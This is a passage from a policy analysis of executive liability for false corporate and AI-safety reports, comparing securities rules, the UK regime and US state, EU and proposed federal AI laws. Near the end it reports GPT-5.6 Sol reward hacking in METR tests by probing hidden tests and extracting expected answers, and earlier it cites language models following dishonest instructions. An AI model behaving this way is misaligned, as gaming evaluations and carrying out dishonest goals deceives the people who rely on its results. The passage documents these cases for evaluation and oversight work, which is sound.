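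This fits false safety reports fairly well, since a wrong finding about a dangerous model could do far more harm than any officer could repay. It fits less well in that the employee in the example controls the risk himself and everyone notices the accident. A chief technology officer controls the accuracy of a compute total only through several layers of staff, and a wrong total may go unnoticed for years. Buell, a law professor at Duke, observes that incentives aimed at managers are both more important and harder to get right when the managers didn't personally commit the offence.

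A more practical complaint is that company fines are too small. Coffee (2022) argues that fines, even record ones, seldom move a company's share price, and that companies can easily absorb them as a cost of doing business. If he is right, directors feel little pressure to discipline anyone. But this supports larger company fines at least as much as personal ones. Steinbuch (2012) argues in *The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk Corporate Behavior* that holding only the company liable is inefficient when it intentionally or recklessly sells products that are too dangerous.

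### Fines that discourage looking

Larger company fines can also discourage a firm from monitoring its staff. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, describe a firm deciding whether to do so. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government discovers one case in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. Monitoring deters two of the five, but it also creates evidence that lets the government discover half of the remaining three cases. The firm would then expect to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so it chooses not to monitor.

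Doubling the fine doesn't help, because it doubles both sides of the comparison. A prosecutor who already suspects something can also get evidence without a confession, by subpoenaing the firm's own monitoring records.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that make misconduct harder from measures that make it easier to discover. Holding the firm liable for all misconduct works well for the first kind, since the firm knows better than any court which locks and approvals it needs. For the second kind, they prefer a high penalty that is cut sharply if the firm monitored, investigated and reported properly, but still leaves the firm bearing the cost of the harm. The weakness of this scheme is that courts must decide what counts as proper monitoring, and they have little experience of doing so for compute logs.

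Their example concerns deliberate wrongdoing, which people stop when they fear getting caught. That fear doesn't stop an engineer from forgetting a cluster, but the distinction still applies to reports. A recount before filing mostly prevents errors. A recount of last year's report can't prevent errors in that report, and if it finds a missing cluster, the company has produced evidence against itself. Unless a voluntary correction earns a large reduction in the penalty, an executive who thinks only of this year's costs won't order a recount of last year's report.

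Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on an entire professional firm, such as an accounting firm, might discourage its members from monitoring for misconduct. But weakening company liability isn't a safe answer. According to ProMarket's introduction to later work by Jennifer Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser, many legal systems limit liability to the board or senior management, which can shield the company and its shareholders from sanctions.

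### When chief executives had to swear

In 2002, the United States ran something close to an experiment on personal liability. On June 27, a month before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent financial reports were accurate, or to explain under oath why they couldn't. The deadline for 688 of these companies was August 14.

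*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examines how share prices responded to certification. If investors had learned something from an executive's oath, shares should have risen at companies that certified and fallen at those that missed the deadline, but they did neither. Bruce Haslem's explanation, as quoted by Florida State University (2007), was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad". That is plausible because more than 95% of the companies certified on time, and those that didn't were already bankrupt or in well-known accounting trouble.

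Banks were different. Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 40 bank holding companies and estimated that certification raised their share prices by 0.85% to 1% relative to what market movements would predict. The rise on the day of certification was statistically significant only for banks that certified at least five days early. Hirtle suggests that the first few certifications may have reassured investors about the remaining banks. Share prices rose more for banks whose assets were harder for outsiders to judge, and analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings varied less over the following year.

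Griffin (2003) sent the SEC a study, written with David Lont, that disputed the finding of no effect. Griffin and Lont measured how far share prices moved in either direction, and found unusually large movements when the SEC issued the order, when Congress passed the Act and when companies first certified. They also criticised the earlier study because its baseline for normal price movements included the days being tested, and because it hadn't allowed for companies that announced their earnings at the same time. These criticisms are fair, but we can't tell from the size of a price movement whether investors welcomed the oath. Griffin thought they were mostly unsure what it would cost. According to Hirtle, a later version of the study also found no significant rise or fall on average.

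All three studies measure what investors learned, not how accurate the reports were. An oath could make an officer read more carefully without moving the share price, because investors might have trusted the accounts already. The sworn statements also covered reports that companies had mostly prepared before anyone knew about the order. The result for banks is more relevant to technical reports, since it suggests that a personal assurance matters most where outsiders can't check for themselves. But it rests on 40 companies over a few weeks, and all of the companies certified.

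### Sarbanes-Oxley did more than add a signature

A better test would compare the accuracy of reports before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that the quality of financial reporting seems to have risen, though the evidence that the Act caused the rise is weak.

Even if the Act did cause it, the officers' signatures might have contributed little. The Act also created a body to inspect and discipline auditors, barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited, and required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years. Consulting and similar work fell from almost 51% of what audit clients paid their auditors in 2002 to about 21% in 2005. Under section 404, most listed companies also had to pay an auditor to examine their internal controls. An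 auditor who tests those controls can find an error that the chief executive would never have noticed, even if she feared being held liable for it.

Small listed companies help researchers separate some of these changes. Congress permanently exempted companies worth less than $75 million from the auditor's examination of controls, but their officers still have to sign. Researchers can therefore learn something about the effect of the examination by comparing companies above and below that threshold, but they can't learn much about the effect of the signature, because officers in both groups have to sign.

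Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that had to correct their published earnings, comparing those just above and just below the threshold for exemption from section 404. After the Act, companies that had to comply with the section were less likely to replace their chief executives over a correction. The researchers attribute this to a "certification effect", in which having to meet a strict rule makes a company look respectable, so it faces less pressure to remove anyone when its accounts turn out to be wrong. They found no such difference for finance chiefs, who are closer to the numbers. If this is right, a demanding reporting law can make chief executives less likely to lose their jobs over an error, and so give them less reason to check.

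### What British regulators found

The UK's Senior Managers Regime is a closer match for proposals about AI executives, because it assigns named duties to named people across a whole business. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on a survey of 140 firms and their senior managers, interviews, and the views of the regulator's supervisors. Of the senior managers who took part, 94% said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. Nearly all the firms said they had built it into their internal practices to some extent.

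Those figures are impressive, but bank managers had some reason to answer favourably when their own regulator asked about its policy. The evaluation also covered whether individuals took more responsibility and had become easier to hold to account, but it was not designed to test whether reports had become more accurate. Firms were cutting executives' pay after bad events, but it was unclear whether the regime had made the cuts larger or more frequent.

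UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, the survey found more caution at the top and less evidence of change among other staff. Those staff matter a great deal to safety and compute reports because they keep the records the reports are built on. Hickman (2023) concluded in *Reforming Bank Culture* that the regime was fit for its purpose in principle but was falling short in practice.

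Fines were rare when the regulator ran its survey. British regulators brought the first case under the regime in 2018, when they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000. The first fine for breaching the rules specific to senior managers, against Carlos Abarca, came only in 2023. If behaviour had improved by 2020, as 94% of senior managers said, frequent fines can't be the reason, though the threat of a fine may have helped. A good part of any improvement may have come from naming each manager against a specific duty in a document that the regulator holds. That would help anyone designing such a system, because recording who is responsible for what costs much less than prosecuting people.

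### Delegation and blame in the laboratory

Field evidence on officers is thin, partly because researchers can't randomly assign liability to companies. Experiments on delegation can vary one factor at a time, but they involve small sums of money and participants who are strangers to each other.

In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber asked participants to share money with a recipient over several rounds. Some participants decided the split themselves, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less through agents, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants could keep hiring agents who shared little without ever telling them to. Similarly, an executive who keeps promoting the manager whose reports show the fewest problems may believe that she has never asked for a false one.

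Delegation also protects the person who delegates from blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one participant choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or pass the choice to a second participant, who gained just as much as the first from the unfair division. A participant who did badly out of the result could then pay to punish the others. The first participant took most of the punishment after choosing the unfair division directly, but the punishment mostly fell on the second if the second chose it after delegation. People delegated more when they could be punished, so avoiding blame was evidently one of their reasons.

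People seem to instinctively blame whoever made the final choice, and executives can take advantage of that by delegating. This is some support for a rule that keeps the senior officer liable after she delegates.

Executives can now delegate to software as well. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, which let them cheat without telling it to lie, only 12% to 16% were honest. In further experiments, language models carried out openly dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so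 the rates for machines may be out of date, but the 12% to 16% figure measures the behaviour of the people setting the goals.

If an officer has an AI system compile a compute total and tells it to use the lower estimate wherever the logs are ambiguous, there may be no engineer to object or to blame. If only the person who typed the false number were liable, nobody would be, so liability would have to cover the officer's instructions.

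None of these experiments involved a legal penalty or a job, and a decision about a few dollars among strangers is a poor guide to how an executive treats a federal filing. They are better evidence about why people delegate than about how large a fine should be.

Regulators should not expect more honest reports from moving the signature to the top of a form. In a 2012 paper, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in than if they signed at the end. Two of the experiments took place in a laboratory, and the third used mileage reports from customers of a car insurer. In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues published six further studies, including a direct replication with 1,235 participants, and found no benefit from signing first. The next year, the research blog Data Colada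 presented evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. These studies compared only positions on the page, so they did not test whether a signature backed by a penalty changes behaviour.

### Should AI executives be personally liable?

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, argues that AI executives should be held personally responsible for decisions that endanger the public. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he points out that they can already be held personally responsible for misstating revenue to investors. He argues that a company's fine is often "just another line item", while its leaders stand to make billions from risky decisions and lose nothing if those decisions go wrong.

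He also writes that a safety checklist covered what to test, but being personally liable made him worry about what it left out and make sure he heard about problems before anyone played them down. If AI executives reacted the same way, the caveats that managers drop from drafts would be much more likely to reach them.

This is one founder's recollection, though, and the rule he lived under differs from the one he proposes. The statute behind John Park's conviction also covers supplements, so prosecutors could have charged Tsetis over a violation without proving that he knew of it. For AI, he wants consequences for leaders who release systems that they know pose serious risks, ignore their safety teams' warnings or underfund the teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He sensibly doesn't want to punish every failure, but an executive who is liable only for risks she knows about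 has less reason to look for others. Penalizing underfunding would partly address this, because an executive can underfund a team without knowing what it would have found, but somebody would still have to decide how much funding is enough.

Critics of personal liability worry first that executives who fear a penalty may make a scapegoat of an expendable employee by having them sign instead, and that the public may be satisfied once that person has gone. The law can address this by requiring a signer who has the power to delay the filing and order a recount, which would rule out a junior compliance manager. The company should also stay liable for the wrong figure, so that its leaders gain little by blaming a colleague. Removing personal liability for executives doesn't protect the people below them either. At Davis-Besse, prosecutors charged the employees and the contractor who were closest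 to the records, and nobody more senior. A duty to take reasonable steps would have given investigators a possible case against an executive who read only the finished letter.

Defensive paperwork is harder to fix. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) reports interviews in which some people praised the UK regime for clearer documentation and more conscientious decisions, while others described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk to protect themselves. The Prudential Regulation Authority had written in 2020 that the early nervousness was fading, but the later interviews suggest that some of it lasted. Defenders of the regime can reply that more documentation was partly the aim, and that a note of what a figure leaves out is useful even if the officer wrote it out of fear. Emails that record only that someone said a figure was fine are much less useful, and a regulator can discourage them by asking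 for the questions and answers behind the figure and giving no credit for volume. This reply only partly answers the objection, because staff who spend time protecting themselves have less time for the count. An evaluation team that already has too little time, like the Army officers with more required training than days to do it in, will produce more paperwork without running more tests.

Personal liability may also deter good people from taking the job. Before the UK regime began, some people worried that it would make senior roles less attractive to outsiders, and the Prudential Regulation Authority later heard that firms might play safe by proposing candidates similar to previous ones. Higher pay can make up for some of the risk. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a careful employee needs only $1,000 more in expected pay to accept a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine. But they assume that he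 is risk-neutral, and a candidate who fears prison will want much more than this calculation suggests.

The standard of fault affects recruitment more than the salary does. Liability only for failing to take reasonable steps should deter fewer candidates than liability for any error, as long as the company lets its officers take those steps. If a good candidate turns the job down because she could not check the figures, the company should fix its records before it looks for someone who would accept the job anyway.

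## Who answers for false reports under AI laws

The state laws on frontier AI pose little risk to a candidate for an executive job who worries about signing a figure she could not check. None of them requires an executive to sign a report, and any fine under them for a false report falls on the company.

California passed the first of these laws, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence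 Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which adds a yearly outside audit. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Because only California's law is in force, it is the only one of the three states that could have penalised a false statement so far.

The European Union regulates the same companies under its AI Act of 2024. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would set federal rules. The details below come from the bill's text of July 22, 2026.

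| Law | What the developer reports | Who is liable | Is an officer named? | What counts as false | Defence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, incidents, risks from internal use | Large frontier developer | No | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | Good faith, if the statement was also reasonable | $1 million per violation |
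| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Large frontier developer | No, only three contacts | The same, plus false information in the disclosure statement | The same, but not for the disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for the disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York, plus an outside audit | Large frontier developer | No, but the auditor assesses whether senior staff have been designated | The same as New York | The same as New York | The same as New York |
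| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, serious incidents, answers to the Commission | Provider of the model | Not in the Act; the Code of Practice allocates roles | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given in answer to a request | The company was not negligent | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Much the same as Illinois, plus responses to independent assessments | Frontier developer of any size | No, only three contacts; the auditor assesses senior staff | A knowingly inaccurate statement in a transparency report, or a material misrepresentation in a response to an assessment | Good faith, if also reasonable, for transparency reports only | $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for the disclosure statement |

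In New York, Illinois and the federal bill, the main contact is responsible only for receiving inquiries from the government. In Britain, by contrast, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager, who can commit an offence if the company's answer to Ofcom is false.

### What the states forbid

The three states use the same wording. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer (one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year) must also tell the truth about whether it follows its own framework.

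Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. So a false claim about how often a model gives bad medical advice would normally fall outside the ban.

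The ban covers more than the reports that the law requires. It would also apply to a misleading blog post, or to a misleading remark by a chief executive in an interview if he made it on the company's behalf. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that anyone knew the statement was false, because the ban doesn't include the word "knowingly".

All three states forbid false statements by frontier developers of any size, but they fine only the large ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest of these. If directors treat company fines as a cost of doing business, as Coffee argues, they are unlikely to worry about this one.

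A developer has to know its training compute to find out whether it has crossed the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but those laws don't list the total among the contents of a transparency report. So the officer in the hypothetical compute case might never have to report a number. If her company believed the figure of 9 × 10²⁵, it would conclude that the law did not apply and publish nothing.

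If the company has revenue of $2 billion, its true total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes it a large frontier developer, and California can fine it for failing to publish a framework and a transparency report. The company can't use the good-faith exception, which applies only to the ban on false statements. The court may consider that the mistake was honest when it decides how severe the violation was, but this isn't a complete defence. The law therefore gives more protection to a developer that makes a careful, honest mistake about its safety tests than to one that makes the same kind of mistake about whether the law applies to it.

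### Whose good faith?

SB 53's ban does not cover statements that the developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers added this exception in amendments that also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

The developer has to meet both conditions, good faith and reasonableness. Good faith depends on what somebody believed, and reasonableness on whether that belief had adequate support, so an honest but careless statement is still a violation. This is close to the reasonable-steps standard described earlier for officers, though a court would judge the company's statement rather than any particular executive's supervision.

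A company has no beliefs of its own, so the court has to decide whose belief matters. The California law does not settle this, and neither do the New York and Illinois laws, which copy the exception.

Suppose an evaluation team runs 31 of its 40 planned safety tests. Its manager writes in the draft report that the team completed its planned testing and found that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. He knows that nine tests were not run, but the chief technology officer approves the draft without knowing this.

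The company has no defence if the court looks only at the author, because he knew the statement was wrong. If the court looks only at the approver, who acted in good faith, the question becomes whether the statement was reasonable. The company would then benefit from the manager having kept the truth from her. This seems a bad result, since it rewards the kind of reporting chain that produces false reports.

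Judging a report only by what its author knew doesn't work either. Suppose the manager reports all the tests accurately as far as he knows, but the officer has a letter from an outside laboratory that got a dangerous result. She approves the draft without disclosing the letter. It would be absurd to excuse the company because the author was honest.

Federal courts have faced a similar question in securities fraud cases. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved the statement, or who supplied information or language for it, and refused to pool the knowledge of everyone in the company. Under that approach, the manager's knowledge would count in the first case and the officer's in the second. A California court need not follow the decision, since SB 53 is not a fraud law, but the decision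 is probably the best starting point.

One difficult case remains. Suppose the laboratory sent its letter to a third employee who had nothing to do with the report and did not forward it, and everyone who worked on the report was honest. Some courts have been willing to combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit approved a jury instruction that treated the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. But this approach is hard to apply to good faith, because every employee may have acted in good faith.

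The second condition handles this case better. A court could accept that everyone acted in good faith and still find the statement unreasonable, because a competent developer would make sure that outside test results reached whoever wrote the safety report. The company would then be liable for a bad reporting system without anyone having to accuse its staff of lying.

The incident-reporting rules give some support for treating what junior staff know as known to the company. In New York and Illinois, the developer has 72 hours to report from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. If the deadline ran only from when a senior officer heard of the incident, a company could gain time by telling her late. If an incident responder's knowledge counts as the company's in setting the deadline, it would be strange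 to ignore it when judging whether the company's report was truthful.

An officer may also find it harder to claim ignorance. California requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers and violations anonymously, and to share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with an officer accused in the report. Illinois has the same rule and exception. If an evaluator had reported the nine missing tests in March, an officer who approved the same claim in July could hardly argue that the claim was reasonable.

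The process covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator probably qualifies, but the infrastructure engineer who counts operations may not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer if he reported a violation. Gluck notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

### Europe: fines for the company, roles for its managers

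Unlike the state laws, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how much compute they used for training. They must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request, and must notify the Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The original timetable gave it this power from August 2, 2026. For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The word "incomplete" matters for the compute case, because if somebody deleted the note "main cluster only" from a total, the figure would be accurate but incomplete.

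The people legally authorised to represent the company must supply the answers. Lawyers may do so on their behalf, but the company stays fully responsible for what the lawyers send. The Act does not provide for a fine on the executive who approved the answers.

European law is also clearer about whose fault counts. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data-protection fines, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be at fault even if its management neither acted nor knew about the infringement. The AI Act uses the same phrase as the data-protection law, "intentionally or negligently", so the court may well read it the same way. If it does, the company in the evaluation case could not defend itself by showing that the manager had deceived the chief technology officer.

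The Act leaves the company's internal arrangements largely to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. For models that pose systemic risk, the Code's safety chapter divides responsibility into four roles:

- oversight, which can go to a risk or audit committee of the board;
- ownership, for executives who run activities that create the risk, such as the head of research;
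- support and monitoring, for at least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer;
- assurance, for someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or another independent body whether the processes are adequate.

The third role is the most useful for reports. At Wells Fargo, the person who vouched for the sales metric ran the division it measured. Under the Code, the head of research could still report that her own model was safe, but a colleague who did not depend on the model's release would have to monitor the work behind that claim. Developers are also expected under the Code to give the people in these roles enough staff, money and access to information.

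None of this makes anyone personally liable. The roles concern managing risk, and a risk officer who monitors it badly does not owe a fine under the Code. The roles would still help an investigator, because the company would have decided in advance who should have noticed the problem.

### The certificate California gave up

California came close to requiring an executive to sign for a developer's compliance with AI safety rules. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill on large AI models. Early versions would have required a developer to certify to a new state agency each year that it was complying with the bill's safety duties. The chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer would have had to sign the certification "under penalty of perjury".

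Opponents warned that founders could go to prison for failing to foresee how somebody would misuse their models. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not be a crime. He was largely right, but California's perjury law also treats stating something without qualification, when the speaker does not know it to be true, as equivalent to stating something the speaker knows to be false. An officer who certified compliance by relying on a manager's email might have worried about that rule. Prosecutors would still have had to prove that she acted wilfully, and an honest belief that her statement was true would probably have protected her.

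In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the perjury wording and the new agency. In the version the legislature passed, the same officer would sign a "statement of compliance" and the developer would send it to the Attorney General. A false statement could still have led to civil action, but not to a perjury charge.

The final version kept a less famous requirement that was probably more useful than the threat of prison. The statement had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including what materials she had reviewed and what testing supported the statement. It also had to give contact details for any third parties she had relied on. The environmental certificates described earlier require the signer to make inquiries but not to record them, whereas SB 1047 would have required a record. In the compute case, the officer would have had to write that she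 had reviewed one email, and most people would look for a second document before signing such a statement.

The requirement had its own weakness, because an officer could have listed 40 documents that her lawyers had picked while certifying compliance with a whole set of duties, some of which required judgement about future harm. A narrower statement about particular findings would have been easier to make honestly.

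Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings, so we can infer little from the veto about his view of the signature on the bill's annual certificate. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, covers many more of a developer's statements than that certificate would have, but it doesn't require anyone to explain how they checked them.

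New York could still require a signature without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the office that will administer it prescribe the form of the disclosure statement and consider additional reporting requirements. The office sits within the Department of Financial Services, whose cybersecurity rule lets a company acknowledge non-compliance and requires its highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer to sign. It is less clear whether the office could demand a certificate about safety findings, but the department has more experience with signed certificates than most regulators.

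### The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban

The federal bill would forbid a frontier developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in a transparency report, or knowingly convey a false impression, on any subject the report must cover. It exempts statements that were in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, much as the states do.

The knowledge requirement and the good-faith exception in the U.S. House of Representatives text fit together badly. In the states, the exception protects people who reasonably believed that a false statement was true. Under the House text, such people have not broken the rule, because they did not act knowingly. The House exception can help only someone who knew that a statement was inaccurate but made it in good faith. That might cover a rounded figure, or a vague description of a safeguard that would be easier to defeat if the developer described it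 precisely.

California law and the federal ban differ in practice on careless errors. If the evaluation manager had honestly miscounted the completed tests because he never opened the log, the company could be liable in California but not under the federal ban. The federal bill gives the company an incentive to learn less, as does a certificate limited to the signer's knowledge.

The bill is also stricter than the state laws because it does not require the inaccuracy to be material and it penalises frontier developers of every size. Each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation, so a company that knowingly left a false finding on its website for 30 days could be fined up to $30 million, if a court agreed that the violation continued until the company corrected the finding. The daily penalty gives executives a good reason to correct errors quickly once they know about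 them.

The ban covers only transparency reports. The bill also requires incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and the ban does not mention either. SB 53, by contrast, covers false statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them.

The bill adds a rule for very large frontier developers, those that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire an independent verification organization, a licensed outside assessor that reports at least every six months on whether the developer is controlling catastrophic risk adequately. The developer then reports to the government on the assessor's main findings and its opinion of the developer's response. A material misrepresentation or omission in this post-assessment report can cost the developer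 up to $1 million a day, even if the developer didn't know of the error, and the bill provides no good-faith exception. An honest omission from this report could therefore create more legal risk for the company than a careless falsehood in a transparency report.

An honest error in counting compute could cost even more. As under the state laws, the transparency report does not have to include the compute total, and a developer that wrongly believed it was under the threshold might publish no reports at all. If a court treated that as one continuing violation for a year, the maximum fine would be $365 million. A court would presumably impose far less for an innocent mistake, but a board that read the bill carefully would still put at least as much effort into counting compute as into wording its safety findings.

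### Auditors sign, and executives do not

The people the bill requires to sign for accuracy work for outside firms. A large frontier developer must have an independent auditor check every year whether it follows its framework, and the lead auditor signs to certify the results. For a very large developer, the assessor's lead partner must certify that the assessment report "is accurate and does not omit any material information". This wording has no qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge", so it is stricter on its face than a section 302 certificate.

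The partner has less control over the records than almost anyone in the developer's management. The bill partly makes up for this by giving the assessor access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and by requiring the report to describe any limits on that access. It also protects the assessor's firm from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless a victim proves wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. The assessor must not knowingly misrepresent anything material, but the section's fines apply to developers, so the main threat to the assessor is losing its licence.

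The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementing the framework. Illinois has a nearly identical audit provision.

The word "empowerment" is well chosen, because a company can easily designate a vice president for safety but will find it harder to show an auditor that she can see the test logs, delay a release and overrule the head of product. An auditor could ask for an example of a release she had delayed. The lack of an example would not prove that she lacked the power, but it would be a good reason to interview her.

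The bill does not directly require the developer to put someone senior in charge, or penalize it for appointing someone without power. The pressure to do so comes mostly from the risk of embarrassment, because the developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy. Redactions can protect trade secrets, security and public safety, so readers should still be able to learn that nobody senior was in charge. It is uncertain whether directors would care, but investors might, particularly if an incident followed.

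The bill requires very large developers and their assessors to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, but its list of violations that carry a fine omits the record-keeping subsection. The list instead includes an adjacent subsection that only lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, which looks like a lettering error. Under the current text, the Attorney General could seek an injunction against a developer that destroyed its supporting records, but the bill's fines would not clearly apply.

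### Where an executive could go to prison

The sections after the assessment rules contain only one provision that clearly threatens an individual executive with criminal punishment. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violates the order, or wilfully directs or induces someone else to violate it, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A chief executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running would be an obvious target for prosecution, even if she did not operate it herself.

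The offence, though, is disobeying the order rather than filing a false report. If the chief executive's staff told her that the model was off, and she sincerely passed this on to the government, she would not have wilfully violated anything.

Individuals who lie to the government can already be prosecuted under a separate law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, which sets a prison term of up to five years for knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency. It would cover false incident reports and risk summaries sent to the Commerce Department, whether or not Congress added an AI-specific offence. In the Davis-Besse case, prosecutors used this law to charge the people who wrote the drafts rather than the executives above them, and they would probably do the same in a case against an AI developer.

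The bill could also stop the states from filling the gap. It would bar them from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. If it does, those states would lose their bans on careless false statements and would have to rely on general laws that the bill preserves, such as those on consumer protection. The bill would probably also prevent a state from later requiring a chief technology officer to certify her company's safety findings.

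## How AI safety findings are recorded and checked

A regulator who suspects that a safety finding is false will trace the published sentence back to the tests behind it. At each step, staff make a record and also make a choice that careful colleagues might have made differently. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a measurement in which one such choice changed the result more than twentyfold. METR measured how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and the same runs gave about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

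### From test design to published sentence

Testers begin by choosing tasks and writing rules for them. METR knows roughly how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, and it reports a model's 50% time horizon. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. The task list and instructions are the record of this step. Staff have to judge whether the tasks resemble anything dangerous and which shortcuts to forbid. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows, so if a task writer forgets to forbid a shortcut, a run that uses it can be scored as a success.

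The runs leave transcripts and a log of the model version, the tools and the number of attempts. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, and let it read the raw chain of thought, the working a model writes out before answering. Staff decide how hard to push the model and how to word its instructions, and METR thinks the wording can affect how often a model cheats. A transcript doesn't show what the model would have done with better prompting, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on them.

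Each attempt then gets a score, which is much more useful later if the scorer also wrote down the reason. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, and a program that only compares answers would have passed that attempt. Any cheating that METR missed would still count as success, even in the lowest of its three figures.

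METR then had to decide what to do with the cheating it had found. It tried three treatments, and gave 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of plausible values) for two of them:

- Counting cheats as failures, its standard method, gave about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

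A simplified example shows how one choice can matter so much. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results, of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

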